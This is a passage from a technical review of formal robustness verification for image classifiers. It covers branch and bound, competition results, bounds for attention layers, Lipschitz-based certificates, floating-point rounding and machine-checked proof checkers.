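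Branch and bound applies the splitting idea systematically. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over all of *X*. If the bound is positive, the verifier is done. Otherwise it splits the problem into two cases, bounds each, discards the cases with positive bounds and splits the rest again. It stops when no cases are left, when it finds a misclassified image, or when it runs out of time.

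The verifier can split on a pixel's range or on the sign of a ReLU's input. Splitting pixels works well when there are few inputs, but even a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values. PyRAT, another verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. In the tiny extractor, splitting the one ReLU gives the margins 2*x*₂ + 0.4 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.4, both at least 0.4. Once the verifier has split every undecided ReLU, only LPs remain, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

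### Shrinking the cases

Recomputing the bounds on every neuron after each split would make later cases easier, but it takes too long. Most implementations therefore keep the bounds from the start of the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens these bounds using linear constraints that the verifier has already computed.

In the tiny extractor, linear bounds showed that A's margin over B is at least 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.1. Only images where this bound is zero or negative still need checking. Since neither pixel is negative, those images have *x*₁ ≤ 0.2 and *x*₂ ≤ 0.067. In this smaller pixel box, *z*₁ is still at least 0.4, but *z*₂ is now at most 0.2. Interval bounds therefore prove a margin of at least 0.2 without any split.

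Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For one constraint, the number of operations is proportional to the number of pixels. In a network with three intermediate layers and 800 to 1,600 undecided ReLUs, updating all limits from the smaller box took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for computing them from scratch.

The other method, complete clipping, minimises each neuron's linear bound directly under the constraints instead of replacing the remaining images with a box. With a single constraint, this linear program reduces to maximising a piecewise-linear function of one variable, and sorting its breakpoints gives the exact answer. With several constraints, the method improves one variable at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

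Clipping reduced the number of cases in branch and bound by up to 96%. The saving in time can be smaller, because clipping itself takes time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the developers report that total running time fell by over 50% for one family of control problems.

### Trying the cheap methods first

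Many claims don't need an exact method, so most verifiers try faster ones first. NNV begins by running the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a coarse star set, then a tighter one, and finally exact star sets, which split at every undecided ReLU.

Some pipelines encode only the late layers exactly. COLT, a method for training networks that are easier to certify, does so only after relaxations fail. A verifier can over-approximate the set of values at an intermediate layer and encode the ReLUs after it in a MILP. This makes the MILP smaller, but its counterexamples may again be spurious. The head check is the extreme case of this approach, since only the last layer is exact and no ReLUs remain to encode.

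The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how much treating a few late layers exactly can add. A language model turns sentences into vectors with 30 entries, and the verifiers receive boxes of these vectors, so the certificates don't cover the language model. The network they check has one layer of 128 ReLUs and two classes. The two strongest tools settled all 1,080 claims within the limit of 20 seconds per claim and found 418 of them true. SuperSimple, which uses only PGD and linear bounds without splitting, proved 161 of those 418.

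SuperSimple's developer built it partly to show which benchmarks need computationally intensive methods. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 claims that the best tool proved. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found all 33 counterexamples that the best tools found, but it proved no claims, while the winner proved 127. The two results differ partly because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the images that basic CROWN could certify.

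### Results on image classifiers

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues list NeuralSAT and PyRAT in second and third place for 2025. A new tool, Vibecheck, came second in 2026. Its developers wrote it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the main image benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them. Any average time limit is the benchmark's total time divided by its number of claims.

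| Benchmark | Classes | Parameters | Pixel change | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 100 | 2.5 and 3.8 million | Not stated | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one ResNet | 200 | 3.6 million | Not stated | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 1,000 | 138 million | Not stated | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Six robustly trained networks | 10 or 200 | Not stated | 1/255 to 8/255 | 6 min (average) | 27 | 11 | 22 |
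| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck refuted one more claim than α,β-CROWN. The larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same architecture as ResNet18, so complete verification of an extractor of this kind is possible. But the CIFAR-100 network has only about a third as many parameters, and its input images have 3,072 pixel values instead of 150,528.

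A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Some of these claims allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs fixed as active or inactive, but others allowed every pixel to change.

The percentages solved don't estimate how many ordinary images a verifier could certify, because the benchmarks leave out easy cases. The robustly trained networks give a better idea, since their developer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Three of the results were:

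| Dataset and pixel change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network has fewer certified images than the narrow one, but it may still be more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%, so which network looks better depends on the verifier's time limit. For TinyImageNet this uncertainty is small, and most of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy comes from images for which a misclassified variant exists.

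Each of these claims covers only images close to one photograph. Athavale and colleagues verify that the network gives any two nearby inputs the same class whenever it is confident about both. Their tool follows the two inputs through the network together and keeps a separate zonotope for the difference between them. It handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer, compared with 15 in total for the best earlier tool, but ResNet18 is still far too large for it.

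### Attention in transformer extractors

A vision transformer uses attention to combine information from different image patches, averaging the patches' values with weights from a softmax. The softmax is curved everywhere, so the ReLU constraints cannot encode it exactly, and verifiers have to enclose it between bounds. This helps explain why the smallest networks in the competition table have the most open claims.

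The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result may be correct, but the benchmark can't confirm it. The benchmark's developers removed the images for which they found a misclassified variant, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe would rarely be penalized. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 claims, so 123 is the safer figure.

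*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows that one step of the attention bound can be solved exactly and quickly. In this step, the verifier has lower and upper limits on the score of each of *K* patches, and a coefficient for how much each patch's value contributes to the margin. It needs the smallest average of the coefficients, weighted by the softmax of the scores, that those limits allow.

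With all other scores fixed, raising one score moves this average in only one direction, so the minimum occurs when every score is at its upper or lower limit. That leaves 2^*K* combinations. The average is smallest when patches with small coefficients have scores at their upper limits and the rest have scores at their lower limits. Sorting the patches by coefficient therefore reduces the search to the *K* + 1 possible cut-offs between the two groups.

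For example, take three patches with coefficients 1, 2 and 5, and let the exponential of each score range from 1 to 2. The four candidates are:

| Patches with the high score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |
| The patch with coefficient 1 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| The patches with coefficients 1 and 2 | 11/5 = 2.2 |
| All three | 16/6 ≈ 2.67 |

The exact minimum is 2.2. Bounding each softmax weight separately gives a range of 0.2 to 0.5 and a lower bound on the minimum of only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the lower bound to 2.1.

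The result is exact only if the scores can vary independently within their limits. In a real transformer, they all depend on the same pixels, so the score box can contain combinations that no image produces, just as the feature box contained (2.8, 3.2). Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can improve on their bound if it uses only the coefficients and the separate limits. A tighter bound requires keeping relations between the scores, or between the scores and the values.

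The researchers built the step into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that classify handwritten digits. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each verifier certified.

| Task | Patches | Pixel change | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 against 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
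| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

With ten classes, nine margins must be positive instead of one, and both verifiers certify far fewer images. The gain is also smaller when more layers follow the attention. On full transformer blocks for pictures of clothing, with a pixel change of 0.02, certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. On selected small attention blocks, the new verifier was 30 to 100 times faster than α-CROWN and gave better bounds for the larger pixel changes.

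## Carrying the result back to images with a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a function's output can move per unit of movement in its input. If the extractor φ has Lipschitz constant *L*, every image within distance ε of a photograph *x* has its feature vector within *L*ε of φ(*x*). The feature region is then a ball of radius *L*ε around φ(*x*), and the ball formula completes the head check. The same constant applies to every photograph, whereas a verifier that bounds each layer has to repeat its computation for each one. Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

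### From feature distance to image distance

The same argument gives a safe radius for each photograph. By the ball formula, the distance from φ(*x*) to the boundary with rival *j* is the margin divided by the length of *w*_y − *w*_j. To move the feature vector that far, an image must differ from *x* by at least that distance divided by *L*. So the class stays the same for every image closer to *x* than

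```
smallest, over rivals j, of   (margin over j) / (L × length of w_y − w_j)
```

In the running example, the distances from (4, 2) were 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 for B and 11/3 ≈ 3.67 for C. If *L* = 4, the head predicts A for every image within 1.41/4 ≈ 0.354 of the photograph.

This certificate appears in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018). *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves a more general version. For any head that gives the same class everywhere within ε of φ(*x*), the whole classifier gives the same class everywhere within ε/*L* of *x*. The proof takes three lines, and the paper calls the theorem "somewhat trivial".

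A smaller *L* doesn't by itself mean a larger safe radius. If a developer halves every feature and doubles every head weight, the logits don't change. *L* falls from 4 to 2, but the distance to the boundary with B also halves, from 1.41 to 0.71, so the safe radius is still 0.354.

### One pair of classes at a time

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a simpler certificate, which uses one Lipschitz constant for the whole network, including the head. The safe radius is the smallest margin divided by √2 times that constant. The √2 comes from the margin being the difference of two logits. If the logit vector moves by a distance *s*, one logit can fall by *s*/√2 while another rises by *s*/√2, which shrinks the margin between them by √2 *s*.

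The Lipschitz constant of a linear head is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in the features. For the example head this is 3, so the whole network's constant is at most 3 × 4 = 12. The radius is 2/(√2 × 12) ≈ 0.118, a third of the pairwise radius.

The head stretches by a factor of 3 only along the direction (1, 1). A step in that direction raises the logits of A and B equally, so the margin between them does not change. The whole-matrix bound still allows for this movement, but the pairwise bound uses only *w*_A − *w*_B, so the equal changes cancel.

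The pairwise radius is never smaller than the whole-matrix radius, because the length of *w*_y − *w*_j is at most √2 times the largest singular value. The ratio between the two radii has no upper limit. Adding (10, 10) to every class's weights, as in the earlier example, leaves the pairwise radius unchanged but raises the largest singular value from 3 to 27, which reduces the whole-matrix radius to 0.013.

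With many classes, a limit on the whole weight matrix also restricts what the head can learn. If the matrix's largest singular value is at most 1, its squared weights add up to at most the number of features. With 512 features and 1,000 classes, the average squared length of a weight vector is then at most 0.512, and this bound shrinks as classes are added. Singla and colleagues relaxed this with last-layer normalisation, which scales each class's weight vector to length 1 and certifies each pair of classes separately. The length of *w*_y − *w*_j is then at most 2 for any number of classes. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) used this normalisation for its certified results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

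### What a single constant leaves out

The distance in feature space is exact, but the image radius is only a lower bound, because the bound *L* must hold even for the worst image and the worst direction.

The previous section's extractor, which maps an image to (4 + *t*, 2 + *t*), shows the effect of direction. If *t* is the only pixel, changing it by 1 moves the features by √2, so *L* = √2 and the certified radius is √2/√2 = 1. The true radius is 11/3 ≈ 3.67, because A's margin over B is 2 for every *t* and A first ties with C at *t* = −11/3. The certified radius is smaller because *L* measures only how far the features move, and here they move parallel to the boundary with B. Linear bounds keep the direction and would certify nearly the whole range.

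For a deep extractor, *L* itself is usually an overestimate. Computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so in practice one multiplies the constants of the layers. A linear layer contributes its largest singular value and a ReLU contributes 1. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, one adds their constants. The product can be far too large because layers stretch in different directions. For example, if one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together leave the features unchanged and have a true constant of 1, but the product of their constants is 4.

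Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step loosens the bound in a network trained without any Lipschitz control. The product of the layers' constants was about 40 times the largest slope they could find anywhere. Using one slope for all images instead of the slope near each image loosened the bound by a further factor of only 1.13. The remaining gap to the nearest misclassified image found by an attack was a factor of 1.82. Most of the looseness therefore came from multiplying the layers' constants, so a better global constant would have helped far more than a separate constant for each image.

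### Training for a small constant and large margins

Developers deal with this by training the extractor so that the product is small and nearly tight. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, describes three ways to do it.

- Add a penalty to the training loss that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so its constant is 1. The penalty only brings the matrix close to orthogonal, so the developer still has to compute a bound for the finished network.
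- Compute each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters by a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training only chooses the angle.
- Start with orthogonal matrices and change the optimiser so that each step leads to another orthogonal matrix.

Orthogonal layers stretch every direction equally, so multiplying their Lipschitz constants does not loosen the bound. The activations between them can still shrink distances, so many designs replace the ReLU with a function that discards less information, such as sorting the values in small groups or taking the absolute value of some of them.

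A known constant is of little use if the margins are tiny, so the training loss has to enlarge them too. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add to each rival's logit the largest amount by which the margin could fall within the target radius. In the running example with *L* = 4 and a target radius of 0.5, the addition is 0.5 × 4 × √2 ≈ 2.83. This raises B's training logit to 10.83, above A's 10, so the loss treats the image as misclassified and training continues to widen the margin between A and B. With a target radius of 0.3, B's training logit is only 9.70, so the loss treats the image as correctly classified. Computing the constant during training takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

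In 2021, Leino and colleagues introduced globally robust networks, which turn the handicap into an extra class. The extra class's logit is the highest rival logit after the handicap is applied. If the extra class has the highest logit overall, the prediction is not certified. Otherwise, it is certified at the target radius. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, explain that this approach computes a bound for each pair of classes once and reuses it for every image. Among later training losses, EMMA adapts the handicap to whichever rival is close, and another does less to widen margins that are already well above the target.

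After training, certifying an image takes one run of the network and one division per rival class. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that this takes milliseconds per image. The feature extractor's Lipschitz constant does not depend on the number of classes, so scaling to 1,000 classes only adds more divisions.

Attention is a serious obstacle because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Its weights depend on the features, so its output can change at an unlimited rate as the inputs grow. Variants with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

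### Certified accuracy on photographs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest figures for Lipschitz networks. Its network uses only orthogonal matrices, absolute values, and shifts that move some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image. The table compares it with two earlier designs, Cayley (2021) and BRONet (2025), using figures from the same paper. "Generated" means that the training data included artificial images from a diffusion model.

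| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Correct | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, generated | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
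| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 21 million | 43.3% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, generated | 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks of two billion parameters for two radii. One classifies 57.0% of the images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. The other classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1. Training the same design for the larger radius therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

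Hu and colleagues report a 3-point lead on ImageNet at the smaller radius, which is correct for networks trained without generated images. But BRONet trained with generated images reaches 40.7% with 86 million parameters, half a point below their result.

These radii are small. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image change equally, each can move by only 0.65 of a step. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each can move by less than a tenth of a step.

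At a radius of 108/255, LipNeXt can be roughly compared with the complete verifiers of the previous section. The ball of that radius contains every CIFAR-10 image whose colour values each differ from the original by at most 1.95/255, along with many others. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of test images over this ball, while α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% for the CNN-7 network over changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. The Lipschitz certificate covers a larger set and needs only one run of the network. LipNeXt also classifies more unchanged images correctly, 92.7% against 83.54%, though the generated training images account for part of that difference.

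Until recently, larger networks helped little. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) ranked Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders in certified accuracy but described adding capacity as a difficulty. On TinyImageNet, one design with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at radius 36/255, less than the 24.7% that Wang and Manchester reached with 39 million. Hu and colleagues found steadier gains from added width. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not raise it.

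It isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart. A classifier could then give each class a logit equal to minus the distance to that class's nearest possible image. It would make no mistakes and have a certified radius of *r* on every image. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* likewise treats the existence of an ideally robust function as a reason for optimism, but its existence doesn't guarantee that it can be found from limited data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy each time, which suggests that a shortage of data explains part of the loss. At that rate, further gains soon require enormous datasets.

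### Three heads on one extractor

The certificate depends on the head as well as on *L*, and Khan and colleagues tested how much the choice of head matters. They trained small convolutional extractors, with 16 features for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 64 for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained each extractor once normally and once with a Lipschitz penalty, then froze it and compared three heads:

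- the linear layer trained together with the extractor;
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side, fitted to the frozen features and copied into a linear layer;
- a prototype head, which stores one example image per class and predicts the class whose example has the nearest feature vector.

The prototype head looks like a different kind of classifier, but with one prototype per class it is also linear. If *p*_y and *p*_j are the feature vectors of two prototypes, then

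```
|z − p_j|² − |z − p_y|²  =  2(p_y − p_j)·z + |p_j|² − |p_y|²
```

The squares of *z* cancel, so the margin is linear. The experiment therefore compares three ways of choosing the weights of a linear head, and the exact check applies to all three.

It also improves on the certificate that Khan and colleagues use for prototypes, which is half the difference between the distances to the two nearest prototypes of different classes. If A's prototype is at (5, 3) and B's is at (3, 5), their formula gives (3.16 − 1.41)/2 ≈ 0.87 at (4, 2), but the boundary, the line *z*₁ = *z*₂, is 1.41 away. The two values agree only when the feature vector lies on the line segment between the prototypes. The distance formula also gives such a margin for a linear layer with softmax, although Khan and colleagues write that this kind of layer has none.

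The table shows accuracy on unchanged images with and without the Lipschitz penalty. For the digits, it also gives the average size of the change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to alter the predicted class. This attack searches for the smallest change that succeeds.

| Head | Digits, correct | Digits, change needed | CIFAR-10, correct | Imagenette, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.24% → 98.36% | 0.91 → 1.79 | 78.97% → 76.31% | 73.20% → 65.19% |
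| SVM | 98.34% → 98.46% | 0.91 → 1.79 | 78.79% → 76.82% | 78.14% → 68.35% |
| Prototypes | 97.82% → 98.09% | 1.57 → 2.93 | 79.18% → 76.49% | 76.40% → 67.19% |

On the digits, both the penalty and the prototypes clearly helped. When PGD could change each pixel by 0.20, the prototype head with the penalty still classified 52.9% of images correctly, while the accuracy of every model without the penalty was close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made no difference to the prototype head under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed an average change of 0.194 with or without it. On Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty did best under PGD as long as accuracy remained substantial. For the two other heads on CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues report a clear benefit from the penalty at small attack sizes in their results section but deny any benefit in their discussion.

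None of these figures is a certified accuracy. *LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under attack, because an attack can fail to find perturbations that cause misclassification. The 52.9% is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy and is not comparable with the LipNeXt figures. Khan and colleagues call the robustness they report empirical.

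They could not certify anything because their penalty does not enforce a Lipschitz constant. During training, they add random noise to each image and penalise the network if the features move by more than 0.032 times the size of the noise. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs still exceeded this limit on the digits and 95% on CIFAR-10. A heavier penalty reduced the violations on Imagenette to 13%, but accuracy fell to 30.69%.

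Random noise is also a poor way to find the worst direction, because a random direction across a digit's 784 pixels is rarely close to the one the extractor stretches most. The average stretch on the digits was 0.028, just under the target of 0.032. If the extractor were linear near an image, an average of 0.028 over random directions with only 16 output features would imply a stretch of at least 0.2 in some direction, six times the target. Dividing by 0.032 would then give a radius at least six times too large.

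Some of the prototype head's advantage over the linear and SVM heads may reflect a less effective attack. Khan and colleagues used one loss function to attack the linear and SVM heads and another to attack the prototype head, with a single random start each.

A certificate would allow a cleaner comparison of the three heads even without a valid *L*. The heads share the same frozen extractor, so *L* cancels in the ratio of any two heads' safe radii. That ratio equals the ratio of their distances from φ(*x*) to the nearest decision boundary, which can be computed from the logits and weights alone.

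This might also explain why the SVM gained less than the prototypes, a result that puzzled Khan and colleagues because they regard both as maximum-margin heads. Their SVM separates each class from all the others together, which keeps the individual weight vectors short. The certificate depends on the margin between two classes relative to the length of the *difference* between their weight vectors, and the SVM's training does not maximise that ratio.

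## Making the proof hold for the program that runs

The head check is exact for real numbers, but both the computer running the classifier and the solver checking it round almost every result. A certificate therefore needs enough margin to cover the rounding errors, and that amount can be calculated. Verification software can also contain bugs, so several groups have written checkers with machine-checked proofs of correctness.

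### Rounding in the head

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. After each multiplication or addition, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number in the format, which changes it by at most a fraction *u* = 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. (Results extremely close to zero follow a different rule, but with 512 features this adds less than 10⁻⁴² to the error in a margin.)

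In a dot product over *d* features, each term *w*_i *z*_i goes through one rounding when the computer multiplies and at most *d* − 1 more while it adds up the terms. The total error is therefore at most

```
γ × (sum over features of |w_i z_i|),     where γ = (1 + u)^d − 1
```

γ is about 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ for 512 features and about 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ for 2,048. Murray notes that this standard bound holds for any order of additions, so it covers any ordinary implementation of the dot product.

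Adding the bias rounds the sum once more. The program also computes the logits of *y* and *j* separately, so their errors can point in opposite directions. Let *m*_i be the largest absolute value of feature *i* in the region. The difference between the two computed logits then differs from the exact margin by at most

```
T  =  κ × (sum over features of (|w_y,i| + |w_j,i|) × m_i)  +  u × (|b_y| + |b_j|)

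where κ = (1 + u)^(d+1) − 1
```

A certificate for the real program requires the exact smallest margin over the region to be greater than *T* for every rival. If it is, the program also ranks *y* first at every feature vector in the region.

In the running example at radius 0.5, *z*₁ is at most 4.5 and *z*₂ is at most 2.5. For A against B, the sum is 3 × 4.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 21, and *T* is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, far below the smallest margin of 1. For a head with 512 features no larger than 2 and weights no larger than 0.1, *T* is at most 0.0063, plus a negligible amount for the biases. In half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, the same formula gives a *T* of about 58 for this head, so hardly any certificate would hold.

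*T* depends on the sizes of both classes' weights, even though the exact margin depends only on the difference between the weights. Adding (10, 10) to every class's weights, as in the earlier example, raises *T* to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

The verifier's own arithmetic can also introduce rounding error. In double precision, γ for 512 features is only 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the verifier can subtract the resulting error bound from its answer. It can also avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions, because every floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two.

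### Multipliers that prove a margin

For a polytope, the check relies on an LP solver, a large program that rounds internally and usually accepts solutions that slightly violate the constraints. MILP solvers have the same weakness. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to exploit roundoff errors to build a network whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Such networks are artificial, but Jia and Rinard (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020) took an already trained network and found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims.

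Fortunately, nobody has to trust the solver, because it can also return a short proof. Take a region *Gz* ≤ *h* and a margin *v*·*z* + *c*, where *v* is the weight difference and *c* the bias difference. The proof is a list λ of multipliers, one per inequality, that satisfies

```
λ ≥ 0,     Gᵀλ = −v,     h·λ < c
```

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives −*v*·*z* ≤ *h*·λ. The inequalities keep their direction because no multiplier is negative. Rearranging gives *v*·*z* + *c* ≥ *c* − *h*·λ > 0.

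At radius 0.5 in the example, the box includes the inequalities −*z*₁ ≤ −3.5 and *z*₂ ≤ 2.5. Adding these two with multipliers of 1, and the other two inequalities with multipliers of 0, gives −*z*₁ + *z*₂ ≤ −1, so A's margin over B, *z*₁ − *z*₂, is at least 1. For C, multiplying the first inequality by 3 proves that the margin, 3*z*₁ − 1, is at least 9.5. For any box, the multipliers are the absolute values of the weight differences, so the closed formula already contains the proof.

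A solver working in floating point might return 0.999 and 1.001 instead of 1 and 1. The sum is then −0.999*z*₁ + 1.001*z*₂ ≤ −0.994, whose left side should be −*z*₁ + *z*₂. The box's limits can correct this. Adding 0.001 times −*z*₁ ≤ −3.5 and 0.001 times −*z*₂ ≤ −1.5 gives −*z*₁ + *z*₂ ≤ −0.999. This proves a margin of at least 0.999, even though the solver's answer was inaccurate.

These proofs are called Farkas certificates, after a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. The name most often refers to multipliers that prove a system has no solution, which must satisfy *G*ᵀλ = 0 and *h*·λ < 0. Adding up the inequalities, each scaled by its multiplier, would then show that 0 is less than or equal to a negative number.

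*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives checkers for both kinds of proof that use only fractions. If the numbers in the problem are fractions and the region is not empty, every true linear bound has such a proof. Gokavarapu also shows that proving a system has no solution needs at most *d* + 1 nonzero multipliers. By the same argument, proving a margin needs at most *d*.

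Proofs stay short even for complicated regions. Setting upper and lower limits on each of 512 features and on the difference between every two produces 262,656 inequalities. But at most 512 of them need a nonzero multiplier, and each contains at most two features, so a checker needs only about 1,500 multiplications per rival class. If each inequality contained all 512 features, it would need about 263,000. Adding fractions also makes them longer, which slows each operation. Gokavarapu keeps the numbers short by multiplying everything by a common denominator and then dividing out common factors.

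The checker must use the region and the weights of the deployed head, not copies that the solver may have rounded. It should also confirm that the region is not empty, which the multipliers do not show.

Multipliers can also justify bounds in the extractor. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, the input to a ReLU is −2*x* − 0.2 and *x* is never negative. Multiplying −*x* ≤ 0 by 2 gives −2*x* ≤ 0, so the input is at most −0.2 and the ReLU always outputs zero. A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), combines such proofs across the cases of a branch-and-bound search. Each case has its own multipliers, and the cases together must cover the original problem. The paper outlines how to test this method on competition benchmarks.

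### A proof checker written in Imandra

A proof checker is much simpler than a verifier, but it can still have bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues proved their checker correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the code they ran is the code they proved theorems about. The checker uses exact arithmetic.

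The checker reads proofs from Marabou, a verifier that solves linear problems and splits into cases at ReLUs. Each proof is a tree. At every branch, the checker confirms that the split corresponds to a real ReLU in the problem or divides the range of one variable. At every end point, it checks multipliers that rule out a counterexample in that case. Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts the whole tree, the original problem has no counterexample. A linear head over one polytope needs no splits, so the tree has a single end point for each rival.

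They tested the checker on networks for predicting vehicle collisions and for steering a robot. They also ran an older C++ checker, which uses floating-point numbers, on the same proofs.

| Task | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Marabou, average | C++ checker, average | Imandra checker, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

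The Imandra checker took 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as Marabou took to find the answers. It was about 900 times slower than the C++ checker on the robot tasks and several thousand times slower on the collision tasks. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are easier to reason about but slower to use. They left out proofs of 5 MB or more and turned off some of Marabou's optimisations, so the figures are weak evidence about larger networks.

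Both checkers accepted every proof, so the slower one found no errors here. Its benefit is the theorem that rules out false acceptances. But the theorem applies to a network that computes with real numbers, so rounding in the deployed network can still produce a counterexample.

### A certifier verified in Dafny

The software that computes Lipschitz certificates is small enough to verify directly, so it doesn't need a separate proof for each image. Tobler and colleagues wrote a complete certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks whether code meets its specification. While building it, they found serious errors in the certifier that Leino and colleagues had published with their globally robust networks.

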